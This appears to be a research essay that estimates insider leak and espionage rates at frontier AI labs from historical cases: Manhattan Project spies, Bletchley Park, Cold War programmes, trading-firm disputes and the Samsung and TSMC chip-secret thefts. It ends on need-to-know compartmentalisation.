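*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) takes its figures from a once-secret report on the project's hiring. The project had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944. That number leaves out most of the people who worked on the project, because turnover was high. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, an average of 20% of construction workers left each month. At Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, the monthly average was 17% for construction workers and 6.6% for the people who ran the plants.

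The Manhattan Project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of them came before the end of the war. These totals may count some people twice. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives a similar figure of more than 500,000 over five years.

Very few of these people knew what they were building. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand people at most, or about 0.4% of the wartime total. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, only project officials and top scientists understood the project's true purpose. Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, asked at his job interview what he would be doing and was told only that it was secret.

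No official count of the people who knew the Manhattan Project's purpose seems to exist. A reasonable guess is several hundred to a few thousand, counting the Los Alamos scientists, senior staff at the other sites and officials in Washington. By that guess, about as many people knew the purpose as a frontier lab has technical staff, while a workforce a hundred times larger knew almost nothing.

### How the compartments worked

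General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, divided it into compartments. According to the Nuclear Museum, supervisors told workers only what they needed to know, and workers could not discuss their jobs with anyone else. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. He also kept most of Congress out. *Documents from Restricted Data*, Wellerstein's collection of papers, includes a February 1945 letter in which Representative Albert Engel threatened to attack the project's budget unless the War Department let him in on the secret. The Secretary of War refused, and Engel eventually gave way.

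Los Alamos was much more open internally. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, set out the rules in a June 1943 memo that Wellerstein describes as a middle ground between the free exchange that scientists wanted and Groves's compartmentalization. Group leaders could grant access to specific information, and division leaders could grant general access to anyone with a clearance by writing a recommendation. The library kept a list of who could read which secret documents.

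Los Alamos also held a weekly technical talk. Groves complained that it revealed too much about the project as a whole, and Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians, according to OSTI, the information office of the US Department of Energy. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from Oak Ridge and the Met Lab, the project's reactor laboratory in Chicago, although Los Alamos needed that information.

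Staff wore badges whose colour showed their clearance. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the highest grade went to scientific and administrative staff and their secretaries. Secretaries needed it because they handled the papers, so more people can have access to a secret than understand it.

Under these rules, Los Alamos was one large compartment for anyone with scientific rank. A machinist was supposed to know only about his own parts, but a theorist could learn how the whole weapon worked, and people with that knowledge were the ones an adversary most wanted as sources.

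### What reached the public

The United States announced the bomb when it attacked Hiroshima in August 1945, about three years after the Army took over the work. Until then the secret had only partly held. American and foreign newspapers had printed leaks about atomic bombs and atomic energy, and Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data describes the project as an "open secret" among Washington politicians and journalists. Early in 1945, seven visiting Indian scientists asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. When security officers investigated, the visitors insisted that they had worked out the secret themselves.

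According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, which cites the Manhattan Project's official history, security agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified project information had reached unauthorised people. Most were accidents, and agents usually reprimanded the offender and mentioned the Espionage Act. Some alarms were false. When Protestant ministers in the South began to preach about the energy in uranium-235, investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Chicago Bible college.

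These cases allow a rough estimate of the leak rate. The count starts in September 1943, but its end date is unclear, so it may cover anywhere from one to three years. With a typical workforce of 100,000, that is 5 to 15 cases a year per 1,000 workers, or 0.5% to 1.5%. Even the lower figure is more than a thousand times the lowest rate that Grimes derived from exposed scandals.

One rate includes minor leaks, such as a construction worker telling his brother-in-law about a strange factory, while the other includes only disclosures that expose the whole secret. The 1,500 cases are only those that agents heard about. They show that people talk often even under wartime discipline, and that most of what they reveal does little harm because they know so little.

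### What reached Moscow

The Manhattan Project aimed to keep the bomb from Germany and Japan, and it succeeded. German and Japanese officials heard rumours, but none of their spies got inside the project, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995). The Soviet Union, then an ally, had far more success spying on it.

Moscow learned of British and American talk about a bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the Army set up the Manhattan Project. The likely source was John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, though he denied it in 1993. A young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, reached a similar conclusion without any spy, after noticing that British and American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to warn him.

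At least four Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos at the time, and each helped Moscow in a different way. All four dealt with implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by detonating explosives all around its core to compress it.

**Klaus Fuchs** was a physicist who had fled Germany and worked on Britain's bomb research. He offered to spy for Soviet intelligence in late 1941 and arrived at Los Alamos in 1944 with a group of British scientists. In the Theoretical Division he played a major role in developing the implosion bomb and gave the Soviets detailed information about its design. He continued to pass secrets from Britain after the war and confessed in January 1950.

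**Theodore Hall** graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest scientist the project recruited to Los Alamos. In the autumn of 1944 he gave a Soviet contact a report on the laboratory's scientists and the basic science of implosion, according to the Nuclear Museum. He later passed on information about the hydrogen bomb. An older page from Los Alamos National Laboratory calls him probably a fairly low-level source, while OSTI regards his material as an important supplement to Fuchs's. Even a thin second report would have helped Moscow decide whether to trust Fuchs.

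**David Greenglass**, an Army machinist, gave sketches of bomb components to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. He also machined models of the implosion lens, the shaped explosive charge that focuses the blast, and handed over a sample of part of the triggering mechanism.

**Oscar Seborer**, an Army electrical technician, is the least understood. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, identified him from released FBI files. His handler, the lawyer Isidore Needleman, claimed in 1955 that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". According to a 1947 Soviet intelligence message, however, his group had hardly been used. Klehr and Haynes suggest he may have helped a different Soviet agency earlier, and note that he received a Soviet military decoration in 1964.

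Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) uses Seborer's jobs to estimate what he could have known. He worked on the circuit that fired the detonators, then on measuring earth shock at Trinity, the first test explosion. He may have learned how to assemble the bomb, but his view of the whole was limited. The laboratory concluded that Fuchs's information was almost certainly the most useful to Moscow.

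OSTI estimates that Soviet spying brought forward the first Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. The device the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 had virtually the same design as the one tested at Trinity four years earlier. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union still had to build an industry, and Wellerstein cites estimates that the effort employed about 600,000 people.

The project's official history, written in 1944 and since declassified in part, stated that prompt action had stopped any substantial loss of information (Aftergood 2014). Agents had foiled several Soviet approaches to scientists at Berkeley and Chicago, and they opened about 100 cases of suspected espionage over the course of the project, but they did not identify any of the four Los Alamos spies during the war.

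### Whether the cases support the 0.5% figure

Dean lists no spies and ranks no employees to support his comparison with the Manhattan Project. If 0.5% of the project's 1,000 most important people were spies, there would have been five, which readers can check against the names of known spies.

Others besides the four at Los Alamos spied on the project. Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo worked on the reactor effort in Canada, and May visited the Chicago laboratory several times. The FBI and Army intelligence identified Clarence Hiskey, a project chemist, as a Soviet source, according to Klehr and Haynes in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*. George Koval, a Soviet military intelligence agent, worked at Oak Ridge.

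OSTI also lists sources whom nobody has firmly identified, including a physicist who moved to Hanford, someone who supplied material on uranium separation, an Englishman, and a stranger who left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York and disappeared. The lists are not entirely reliable. OSTI includes a source codenamed Perseus, but Klehr and Haynes argue that Soviet intelligence later invented the Perseus of KGB memoirs to protect Hall.

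| Spies counted | Number | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos scientists (Fuchs, Hall) | 2 | 0.2% |
| All four at Los Alamos | 4 | 0.4% |
| Also May, Pontecorvo, Hiskey and Koval | 8 | 0.8% |
| Also the four unidentified sources | 12 | 1.2% |

0.5% is a fair reading of the record, but so are 0.2% and 1%. The figure depends on whether a machinist and an electrical technician belong among the 1,000 most important people. They do if importance means access to something the Soviets wanted, but not if it means knowledge of the whole weapon. If 3,000 people had comparable access, the eight named spies would be only 0.27% of them.

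Chance adds more uncertainty. Finding four spies in a group of 1,000 is compatible, at 90% confidence, with an underlying rate of about 0.14% to 0.9%. The count can also rise as more spies are discovered. At Los Alamos, the number of known spies was zero in 1945, two after the arrests of 1950, three after the government released decoded Soviet cables in 1995, and four in 2019.

Applying the rate to an AI lab requires bigger assumptions. Most of the Manhattan Project's spies volunteered, mostly because they believed in communism. The American Communist Party had thousands of members, including many physicists before the war, so Soviet intelligence had a supply of sympathisers that a modern adversary may lack. But the project also screened and watched people more closely than any lab does. Dean's definition also includes people coerced by an adversary, and the project offers little evidence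 about them.

The wartime record therefore supports a rate of a few compromised people per thousand. Dean's forecast that the rate will rise to 1% in 2026 rests instead on his expectation that spies will take more interest in AI.

The record partly supports the assumption that people become compromised independently. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were at Los Alamos at the same time, and none knew the others were spying. But Greenglass passed secrets through his wife and brother-in-law, and Seborer belonged to a group that included two of his brothers.

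### Bletchley Park

The contrast between public and adversary leaks is clearest at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers read messages that Germany had enciphered on Enigma and other machines. Its staff peaked at about 9,000 in early 1945, by the usual count. Most saw only one step of the work, such as running a machine or indexing names. The staff worked under the Official Secrets Act, which allowed the government to imprison anyone who talked.

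Apart from a few foreign accounts, the secret stayed out of print until 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, who had organised the distribution of the intelligence, published *The Ultra Secret*. Germany never realised during the war how much Britain could read.

Bletchley provides a test of Grimes's leak rates. Nine thousand people kept its secret for the 29 years after the war, which is about 260,000 person-years, ignoring deaths. At Grimes's lowest rate, about four leaks per million person-years, the chance of no public exposure in that time is about one in three. At his highest, 245 per million, it is practically zero. The secret's survival therefore fits the low rate and is hard to reconcile with the high one. A low rate makes sense because the staff were proud of their work and had no scandal to expose.

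But the Soviet Union had known about the codebreaking at Bletchley for decades. Cairncross, who probably also passed on the first news of the bomb, worked there in 1942 and 1943 and gave the Soviets decrypted German messages, including some about German plans for the battle of Kursk. Kim Philby, another Soviet spy in British intelligence, also knew about the codebreaking. A historian relying only on newspapers would consider Bletchley an almost perfect secret.

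### Satellites, a stealth aircraft and a submarine

Cold War programmes relied more on private contractors, so they more closely resemble an AI lab and its suppliers. Their workers are also harder to count, because each firm hired its own people and many knew only that their job was secret.

CORONA was the first American programme to photograph the Soviet Union from space. It returned its first film in August 1960 and flew until 1972. The government passed off the early launches as scientific flights called Discoverer. Lockheed, Eastman Kodak, General Electric and the camera maker Itek worked on CORONA. President Clinton declassified the pictures in 1995, but the programme's existence had stopped being a well-kept secret long before. In 1964 a film capsule came down in Venezuela, where locals found it and took it apart. Soviet officials could also track the satellites and guess their purpose.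 The government protected the quality of the pictures much better than the fact that it was taking them.

HEXAGON, a larger film satellite, flew from 1971 to 1986. Its contractors included the optics firm Perkin-Elmer in Danbury, Connecticut, whose employees could not tell their families what they made until the government declassified the programme in 2011.

Soviet intelligence did obtain secrets from related satellite programmes. Christopher Boyce, a young clerk at the contractor TRW, and his friend Daulton Lee sold the Soviet Union documents on other American satellites in the mid-1970s. In 1978 William Kampiles, a former junior CIA employee, sold it the manual for the KH-11, a newer type of reconnaissance satellite, for $3,000. Boyce and Kampiles were not senior engineers, but their jobs gave them access to secret documents.

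The F-117 was a Lockheed attack aircraft designed to be almost invisible to radar. It first flew in June 1981, and the Air Force acknowledged it in November 1988. For most of those years it flew only at night, from a remote base in Nevada. The government had confirmed in 1980 that it was working on stealth, and by the mid-1980s journalists were writing about a secret stealth fighter. In 1986 a toy company sold a model of it. The model had the wrong shape, so the designers had kept the valuable part of the secret even though people were openly discussing the aircraft. No public case shows an insider passing the design to the Soviet Union in those years.

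One of the basic ideas behind Lockheed's stealth aircraft was already public. The company's engineers drew on a 1962 work by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev on how edges scatter radio waves.

The secret of the *Glomar Explorer* reached the press. The CIA built the ship to lift a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific, and the industrialist Howard Hughes provided a cover story about mining the seabed. In June 1974, burglars broke into a Hughes office in Los Angeles, and the CIA feared that they had taken a paper describing the project. The ship raised part of the submarine that summer. The search for the stolen papers spread the story to police officers and reporters. CIA director William Colby persuaded several editors to hold it, but the *Los Angeles Times* printed an early version in February 1975, and the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast it the following month. The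 CIA gave up its plans for a second recovery attempt.

Here too, the secret may have leaked to the adversary first. According to later Russian accounts, an anonymous note warned the Soviet embassy in Washington about the plan. Soviet ships watched the *Glomar Explorer* at work and did not intervene.

| Programme | Workforce | People who knew the central secret | The public | An adversary or rival state | Source |
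|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 at peak, about 485,000 by August 1945 | No count, perhaps hundreds to a few thousand | Rumours, then an official announcement after about 3 years | Moscow knew of bomb research in 1941 and had design details by 1945. Germany and Japan did not get in | Wellerstein, OSTI |
| Bletchley Park | About 9,000 at peak | No count | 1974, 29 years after the war | Moscow by 1943. Germany did not find out | Common estimate, Winterbotham's book |
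| CORONA | No reliable total | No count | 1995, 35 years after the first film | Moscow could guess the purpose | Declassification order |
| HEXAGON | No reliable total | No count | 2011, 40 years after the first launch | Leaks from related satellites | Declassification |
| F-117 | No reliable total | No count | Rumours, then confirmed in 1988, after 7 years | No public insider case | Air Force announcement |
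| *Glomar Explorer* | No reliable total | No count | 1975, about 5 years after work began | Probably warned in advance | 1975 press reports, Russian accounts |

### What is missing from the record

The table probably overstates how often state programmes are publicly exposed, because it cannot include those that are still secret, some of which may have stayed hidden for 50 years with thousands of staff. The last column may also understate what every programme lost to adversaries, because it omits spies whom nobody has found.

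Governments also hide spies they know about. The FBI learned of Hall's espionage in the early 1950s, but he refused to confess, and the government would not reveal in court that it had decoded Soviet cables. The FBI first heard about Seborer through two brothers who were informing on the leadership of the American Communist Party. Questioning his friends too openly would have put those informants at risk, and by then he was in the Soviet bloc. Seborer died in Moscow in 2015, at about 93, without being charged, and his role did not become public until 2019.

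A company that finds a spy has its own reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement would worry customers and investors. It might also have a spy and not know, as the Manhattan Project's confident history of 1944 shows.

### What helped the secrets hold, and what a lab lacks

According to the Manhattan Project's official history, people protected information mostly out of patriotism and loyalty to the men who were fighting. Loyalty also motivated most of the spies, who felt bound to a cause they put above the project. An AI lab's staff may be loyal to their employer or its mission, but many of them have friends at competing companies and may soon work there.

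Wartime governments had powers over individuals that no company has. When agents found that Soviet intelligence had approached scientists at Berkeley, they put the scientists under surveillance and, where possible, had the Army draft them and send them to work elsewhere. In 1942 Vannevar Bush, who then oversaw fission research, suggested that the government might eventually take in nearly every physicist who knew the subject and keep them under control. Scientists at Los Alamos also had no rival American bomb project to join, whereas a researcher at a San Francisco lab can choose among several employers within a few miles.

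The legal threat was also heavier. Greenglass received 15 years, and the government executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. Linwei Ding received less than a year for taking Google's files, though for theft rather than espionage. Severe penalties didn't deter everyone, and Hall and the Seborers escaped them. The penalties probably had more effect on the many people tempted to talk than on the few who had decided to spy.

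Vetting protects secrets less well than its reputation suggests. By 1942 the FBI was handling 110,000 requests for name checks a month, and the big sites rejected large numbers of applicants. Yet among the spies, Fuchs arrived through the British, Greenglass and Seborer came through an Army unit for technically trained soldiers, and only Hall joined as a scientist the project had recruited itself. Officials also overrode vetting when they needed someone. In 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, one of the main fission scientists, because of petitions he had signed, and Bush overruled it. A lab that wants a particular researcher will be tempted to do the same. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 that the labs did basically no background checks, and argued that only a government could vet staff intensively and threaten leakers with prison. Some labs have probably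 become stricter since.

The Manhattan Project hired hundreds of thousands of outsiders and lost many of them within months. This did not in itself ruin the project, because it put them in jobs where they could learn very little. A frontier lab that doubles in size each year often puts new hires in roles where they can read the code. The physical nature of the Manhattan Project's work also helped Groves, because a person could run a uranium plant without knowing what the uranium was for, whereas an engineer debugging a training run usually has to understand it.

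A company can copy one of these protections without the powers of a state by limiting how many people know the whole secret. Groves did this on an enormous scale, though the weekly talks at Los Alamos show how hard scientists will push against it. Limiting access could not easily have stopped Fuchs, because his work on the bomb's design would have put him inside almost any compartment Groves could have drawn.

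## How trading firms and chip makers keep secrets that many staff know

Private employers have tried for decades to keep secrets without a wartime government's powers, even though their staff are free to leave for a competitor. Quantitative trading firms, for example, use mathematical models to find small, exploitable patterns in prices. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner reports that several people told him they could, in an hour's conversation, tell a competitor enough to wipe out their firm's *alpha*, the profit it makes beyond ordinary market returns. Yet these firms keep their secrets and stay profitable. He finds this encouraging because an AI lab employee could explain many algorithmic secrets just as quickly.

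The evidence is second-hand, from unnamed people judging their own firms. It is also biased in the opposite direction from Grimes's three scandals, because a trading firm whose best strategy leaked early probably never grew rich enough to become a well-known example.

### Renaissance Technologies

The most admired of these firms is Renaissance Technologies, founded on Long Island by the mathematician Jim Simons. BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box* reports that the firm has roughly 300 employees, about 90 with doctorates, and that its Medallion fund made about $55 billion in profit over 28 years.

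Renaissance does not seem to compartmentalize information. Faster Than Normal's *The Number That Shouldn't Exist* quotes Simons telling an audience at MIT in 2010 that the firm makes sure "everyone knows what everyone else is doing". If that is accurate, probably between 90 and 300 people know something valuable about the strategies.

The firm relies on contracts and money instead. According to a press report quoted in Attention Economy's *Jim Simons* (2021), a blog post, employees sign a non-disclosure agreement when they join and a non-compete after a couple of years, and they receive a share of the profits. Simons also credited low turnover. The Medallion fund is open only to employees and a few people with close ties to the firm. Its profits come to about $2 billion a year, or $6.5 million for each of 300 employees, though the real split must be very unequal. Employees who leave for a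 rival can expect to lose access to the fund, and giving the method away would reduce the value of their own investment.

Even so, Renaissance has had at least one serious dispute. It sued over two former employees who, it alleged, had used its algorithms to build an automated share-trading system for a rival hedge fund, Millennium Partners. Millennium paid $20 million in 2007 to settle, according to *Renaissance Technologies Corp. Settles Trade Secrets Dispute* (2009), an account by Cravath, the law firm that represented Renaissance.

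If Renaissance averaged 200 employees over those 28 years, one known leak in 5,600 person-years gives a rough rate of about 180 leaks per million person-years. That is more than 40 times Grimes's lowest estimate and not far below his highest. At that rate, a secret held by 1,000 people would have about a 16% chance of leaking each year. The true rate could be much higher or lower, since this estimate rests on a single case and leaves out any leaks that the firm didn't notice or take to court.

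### Jane Street against Millennium

Jane Street had more than 2,600 employees in 2024, closer to the size of a frontier lab. That April it sued Millennium and two of its own former traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood. Jane Street's *Amended Complaint* (2024) gives an unusually detailed account of how a trading firm protects a strategy, though it presents only Jane Street's side and the most sensitive passages are blacked out.

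Jane Street began the research in 2018, and the team grew from five people to about 25, or about 1% of the company. That fits Aschenbrenner's guess of dozens of people per breakthrough. The firm restricted access to sensitive data and algorithms, and everyone signed a confidentiality agreement. Schadewald's agreement covered information held in his "mind or memory" as well as on paper. It exempted his general skill and experience, but not combinations of public and confidential facts.

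Jane Street did not usually ask for non-competes because it thought they would damage its collaborative culture. Many trading firms use them, or put departing staff on *garden leave*, paying them for months not to work for a competitor. Schadewald gave notice on 5 February 2024, and Jane Street believed he was trading on its strategy at Millennium by early March.

A paid delay would have been cheap by comparison. Hedgeweek reported that the strategy earned $1 billion in 2023, a figure disclosed at a court hearing. That is about $4 million per trading day, so paying each of the two traders $10 million to stay at home for six months would have cost five days of profit. But Jane Street would have had to know whom to pay. It had never sued a former employee in its first 24 years, although some had gone to competitors, and long paid leave for everyone who left would have cost far more.

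An employee can take secrecy seriously for years and then see it differently once he works elsewhere. Schadewald had worried about leaks, and had suggested taking the strategy's profits out of the firm's internal accounts because such a large number might attract attention. He signed a revised confidentiality agreement six weeks before he resigned.

Jane Street noticed the suspected leak quickly. It said its profits from the strategy fell within days of Schadewald's arrival at Millennium, and that a new market participant began placing orders that mirrored its own. The Fashion Law's *The $1B Jane Street Clash Shows the High Stakes of Intangible Assets* puts the alleged fall at 50% in March 2024. A trading strategy exploits a limited opportunity, so a second firm using it takes profit from the first.

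The lawsuit was much less effective than the detection. The defendants denied that there were secrets to steal, and BNN Bloomberg reported that Judge Paul Engelmayer was sceptical too. He ordered Jane Street to specify the secrets in a document that, for the time being, only the court and outside lawyers could read. Millennium argued that Jane Street had suffered no harm, since its profits from trading in India had reached a record after the two men left. Private messages began to come out as the sides exchanged evidence before trial, and Claims Journal (2024) noted that the process threatened to expose more than either firm wanted.

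Jane Street and Millennium agreed to drop the case in December 2024 on undisclosed terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street-Millennium Trade Secrets Fight Ends in Settlement* (2024). No court decided whether the traders had taken anything. By then the public knew that the strategy involved Indian options and how much it earned, which Jane Street had tried to keep quiet. India's securities regulator began an inquiry after press reports about the lawsuit, and in July 2025 it temporarily barred Jane Street from the country's markets, alleging manipulation, which the firm denied.

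Legal action can also fail outright. Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge funds, took two former employees to private arbitration after they founded a small competitor called Tekmerion. After nearly three years, the two won $1.99 million in legal fees, according to Institutional Investor's *Bridgewater and Tekmerion the Startup Accused of Stealing Its Secrets*.

These cases support a weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's. Trading firms keep their methods out of the newspapers, and most people who leave apparently don't ruin their old employer. But one or two people can take a strategy to a competitor, and the firms have no reliable way to get it back.

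### Twelve pages from Samsung

A chip factory turns a disc of silicon into chips by depositing, etching, heating and cleaning thin layers of material. A modern process has hundreds of these steps, and thousands of employees know parts of it. The company records the whole sequence in a process recipe, including the equipment and conditions for each step.

South Korean prosecutors have spent several years investigating how such a recipe reached CXMT, now China's largest maker of DRAM, the chips computers use as working memory. The recipe was Samsung's, for a generation of DRAM called 18-nanometre. Samsung had invested around 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion) in developing the process, according to DIGITIMES.

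Investigators found that in September 2016 a Samsung engineer named Park copied the process specifications by hand onto 12 pages of notes and carried them out of the company. He then joined CXMT. The resulting CXMT recipe had 615 steps, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung manager's apology for leaking tech to CXMT*. Twelve handwritten pages hold roughly 20 kilobytes of text, or a little over 30 characters per step, and controls on large file transfers would not have stopped Park from taking them.

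Jeon, a former manager who joined CXMT after 28 years at Samsung, testified that CXMT's first draft of the recipe was far from complete and that it came together quickly once Park arrived. He also said that CXMT's chief executive at the time, David Wang, called in Korean employees in late 2016 and told them to hand over everything they had from Samsung, threatening to report them to the Korean government if they refused, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*. If so, people who had moved only for better pay were pressured to steal after they arrived, when it was hard to refuse.

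Most of the other defendants say they never knew that anyone had taken the recipe, and that former Samsung engineers rebuilt the process from their combined experience and memories. The courts have yet to rule on that defence for several of them. Jeon testified that the engineers who were there before Park had not managed a complete version, which counts against the defence. But Park brought his own expertise as well as his notes, so nobody can tell how much the notes added.

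Samsung's contracts barred engineers from working for competitors for two years after they left, and in 2023 a Korean court enforced such a clause against a DRAM researcher who wanted to join the American company Micron. newmoney's *Μέσα στον πόλεμο για τα ταλέντα στον τομέα των μικροτσίπ*, a Greek report, quotes a former employee who said that Samsung tracked some leavers to discourage others from leaving. He also said that a decade ago Samsung worried more about SK Hynix and Micron than about Chinese firms. CXMT offered the engineers at least double their previous pay after tax, and it hired some of them in the name of a fertilizer company it had set up.

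Investigators discovered the theft only in 2022, when they found photographs of the recipe in a PowerPoint file on a server while working on a separate case. They arrested and indicted ten people, but Park remains at large.

It is hard to establish how much the recipe helped CXMT. In 2018 the company committed 1.5 trillion won to buying a full set of equipment at once, which Jeon thought no company would do without a recipe it was sure of. A South Korean court linked the recipe to CXMT's 10% share of the world market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap*. But *Кража века в мире чипов* (2026), a Russian account of the case, notes that copying a chip also requires the transistor and capacitor designs, the layout, and the masks that print the patterns. CXMT began making 18-nanometre chips in 2023, seven years after Park copied his notes. An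 experienced company usually needs three to five years to develop a new DRAM process, and a newcomer needs longer, so the recipe may have saved CXMT years or very little time.

### Photographs from TSMC

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, lost secrets to one of its suppliers. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had moved to the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, the local arm of a Japanese maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. He wanted TSMC to buy more of Tokyo Electron's machines for its new 2-nanometre process, and asked former colleagues for help.

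From August 2023 to June 2025, three TSMC engineers opened confidential files on their work laptops for Chen to photograph, or photographed the files themselves and sent him the pictures. They met in company meeting rooms, in two of the engineers' homes and in a bar, according to the Taiwanese newspaper report *台積電洩密案／台灣東京威力行銷主管湮滅證據 獲緩刑3年定讞* (聯合新聞網). Most of the material concerned etching for the 2-nanometre process, and one engineer also supplied files on the next generation. According to a report in Newsday, the court thought Chen mainly wanted to do better at his job.

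TSMC found irregularities in an internal investigation and went to the authorities in July 2025, almost two years after the photographs began. Prosecutors arrested six people that summer, according to Fortune (2025). The court convicted five, along with Tokyo Electron Taiwan, the first company prosecutors charged under the part of Taiwan's National Security Act that protects key technologies. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the secrets had reached anyone else.

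Nobody outside TSMC knows how many employees could open those files. If the number was between 2,000 and 10,000, the three who helped Chen were between 0.03% and 0.15% of them. That share is below Dean's 0.5% for a leading lab, but it counts only people caught helping one former colleague. Chen also already knew whom to ask, so he didn't have to search thousands of strangers for someone willing.

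Courts in Taiwan and South Korea have imposed heavy sentences by the standards of trade-secret cases. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reported the original TSMC verdicts. The Supreme Court rejected two appeals that July, as Focus Taiwan reported in *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. In South Korea, 세계일보's *‘반도체 기술 중국 유출’ 전 삼성전자 부장 재상고 기각* covers another former Samsung manager, Kim, who set up a Chinese company to build deposition equipment and recruited three people from equipment makers. *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which a man passed secrets to Chinese companies while applying to them for jobs.

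| Case | What left | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC to Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Photographs of files on the 2-nanometre process and its successor | Engineers: 10, 6, 3 and 2 years. Marketing manager who deleted evidence: 10 months, suspended. Company: fine of NT$150 million (about $4.7 million), suspended on condition that it pays the same sum to TSMC and the treasury | Focus Taiwan, 聯合新聞網 |
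| Samsung to CXMT | DRAM recipe of about 600 steps | Ten indicted. Jeon: 7 years, cut to 5 on appeal. Other trials continue | Korea JoongAng Daily |
| Samsung to a Chinese equipment start-up | Designs for deposition equipment | Kim: 6 years 4 months and a fine of 200 million won. Two accomplices also convicted | 세계일보 |
| SK Hynix to Chinese companies | Image-sensor technology | 18 months, upheld on appeal | Wang |

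Long prison sentences did not prevent these thefts, though they may have discouraged others. They also came late; Jeon received his first almost ten years after Park copied the recipe.

### Which industry a frontier lab resembles

The next table compares the two industries with a frontier lab. The lab entries draw on the K2 recipe and the earlier estimates for OpenAI.

| | Trading strategy | Chip process | Training recipe |
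|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Signals, rules of thumb and some trained models | Hundreds of steps, with conditions for each | From a one-line rule to many code repositories |
| People who know a part in detail | About 25 for one Jane Street strategy, perhaps 90 to 300 at Renaissance | Probably thousands | 100 to 900 at OpenAI, or more |
| What a person can remember | Often enough to ruin the strategy | One area of the process, rarely the whole | Ideas, key settings and failed experiments, but not the code |
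| What the recipient needs | Capital and a trading desk | A factory, equipment, masks and experienced engineers | A large computing cluster, data and engineers |
| Turnover | Low at Renaissance | Long careers, with waves of departures in bad years | Perhaps 10% a year, between labs in the same city |
| Legal tools | Confidentiality agreements, and often non-competes or paid leave | Two-year non-competes and national-security laws | Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law |
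| How the owner notices a leak | Profits fall within weeks | A rival's product, a raid or an internal check, often years later | A rival's model improves, with no clear cause |

A lab's workforce looks more like a trading firm's. Its highly paid researchers work openly with one another and could explain a valuable idea over dinner. Anthropic's headcount in May 2026 was close to Jane Street's in 2024. But two of the protections that trading firms use are missing or weaker at a lab in California. State law voids non-competes, and a lab's shares tie its staff to the company less tightly than the Medallion fund ties employees to Renaissance. An engineer who owns shares worth millions loses almost nothing if a competitor learns one of the lab's hundreds of techniques, while a trader who gives away the main strategy may destroy most of his stake's value.

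As a whole, though, the training recipe is more like a chip process than a trading strategy, both in its size and in what a recipient needs to use it. A stolen copy does not immediately reduce the owner's revenue, so a leak can go unnoticed for years. Chip makers also face the adversary that worries Aschenbrenner most, a foreign industry that its government wants to succeed. The known cases involving trading firms concern competitors within reach of the same courts, and no public case shows a state making a serious effort to steal a trading strategy.

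Chip makers are the better guide to theft by a foreign state, and they have kept their secrets less well than the trading firms. Samsung had non-competes, a court willing to enforce them and stronger criminal laws than those that protect an American lab, yet its recipe still leaked in 12 handwritten pages. The trading firms are a better guide to what passes between neighbouring labs when a researcher changes jobs.

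Chip makers are much better protected than AI labs after a recipe is stolen, because a rival still needs years to build and tune a factory. By the time CXMT produced 18-nanometre chips, Samsung had moved on several generations and so kept much of its lead. A competitor that already has the computing power could put a lab's stolen training method to use in about three months, well before a secret like the method behind o1 would lose its value.

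## How far need-to-know rules can cut the number

A lab cannot stop its researchers from leaving, but it can decide what each of them learns. Under a *need-to-know* rule, people see only what their own tasks require. A lab that applies the rule seriously divides its know-how into *compartments*, each with its own list of authorised people. It can copy only part of General Groves's system, because most of its technical staff have to understand what they are working on.

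### One request at five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five *insight security levels*, ISL1 to ISL5, each a set of measures meant to stop attackers of the same rank. ISL1 should stop hobbyists, and ISL5 might stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Compartments begin at ISL2. To show how compartments work, the researchers follow one request through a fictional company whose training team has found a combination of techniques and settings that produces a model of a given ability with much less computing power than competitors use. Dr. Chen, who works on data, needs to know how the method's efficiency depends on the mixture of data so she can choose which data to collect next.

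In a company with no compartments and careless habits, Chen asks a colleague about a training method over Slack. The colleague pastes the whole method into a channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves a copy on her laptop. An attacker who gets into her laptop, or the account of anyone who can read the channel, can get the whole method, and the company cannot work out afterwards how many copies exist.

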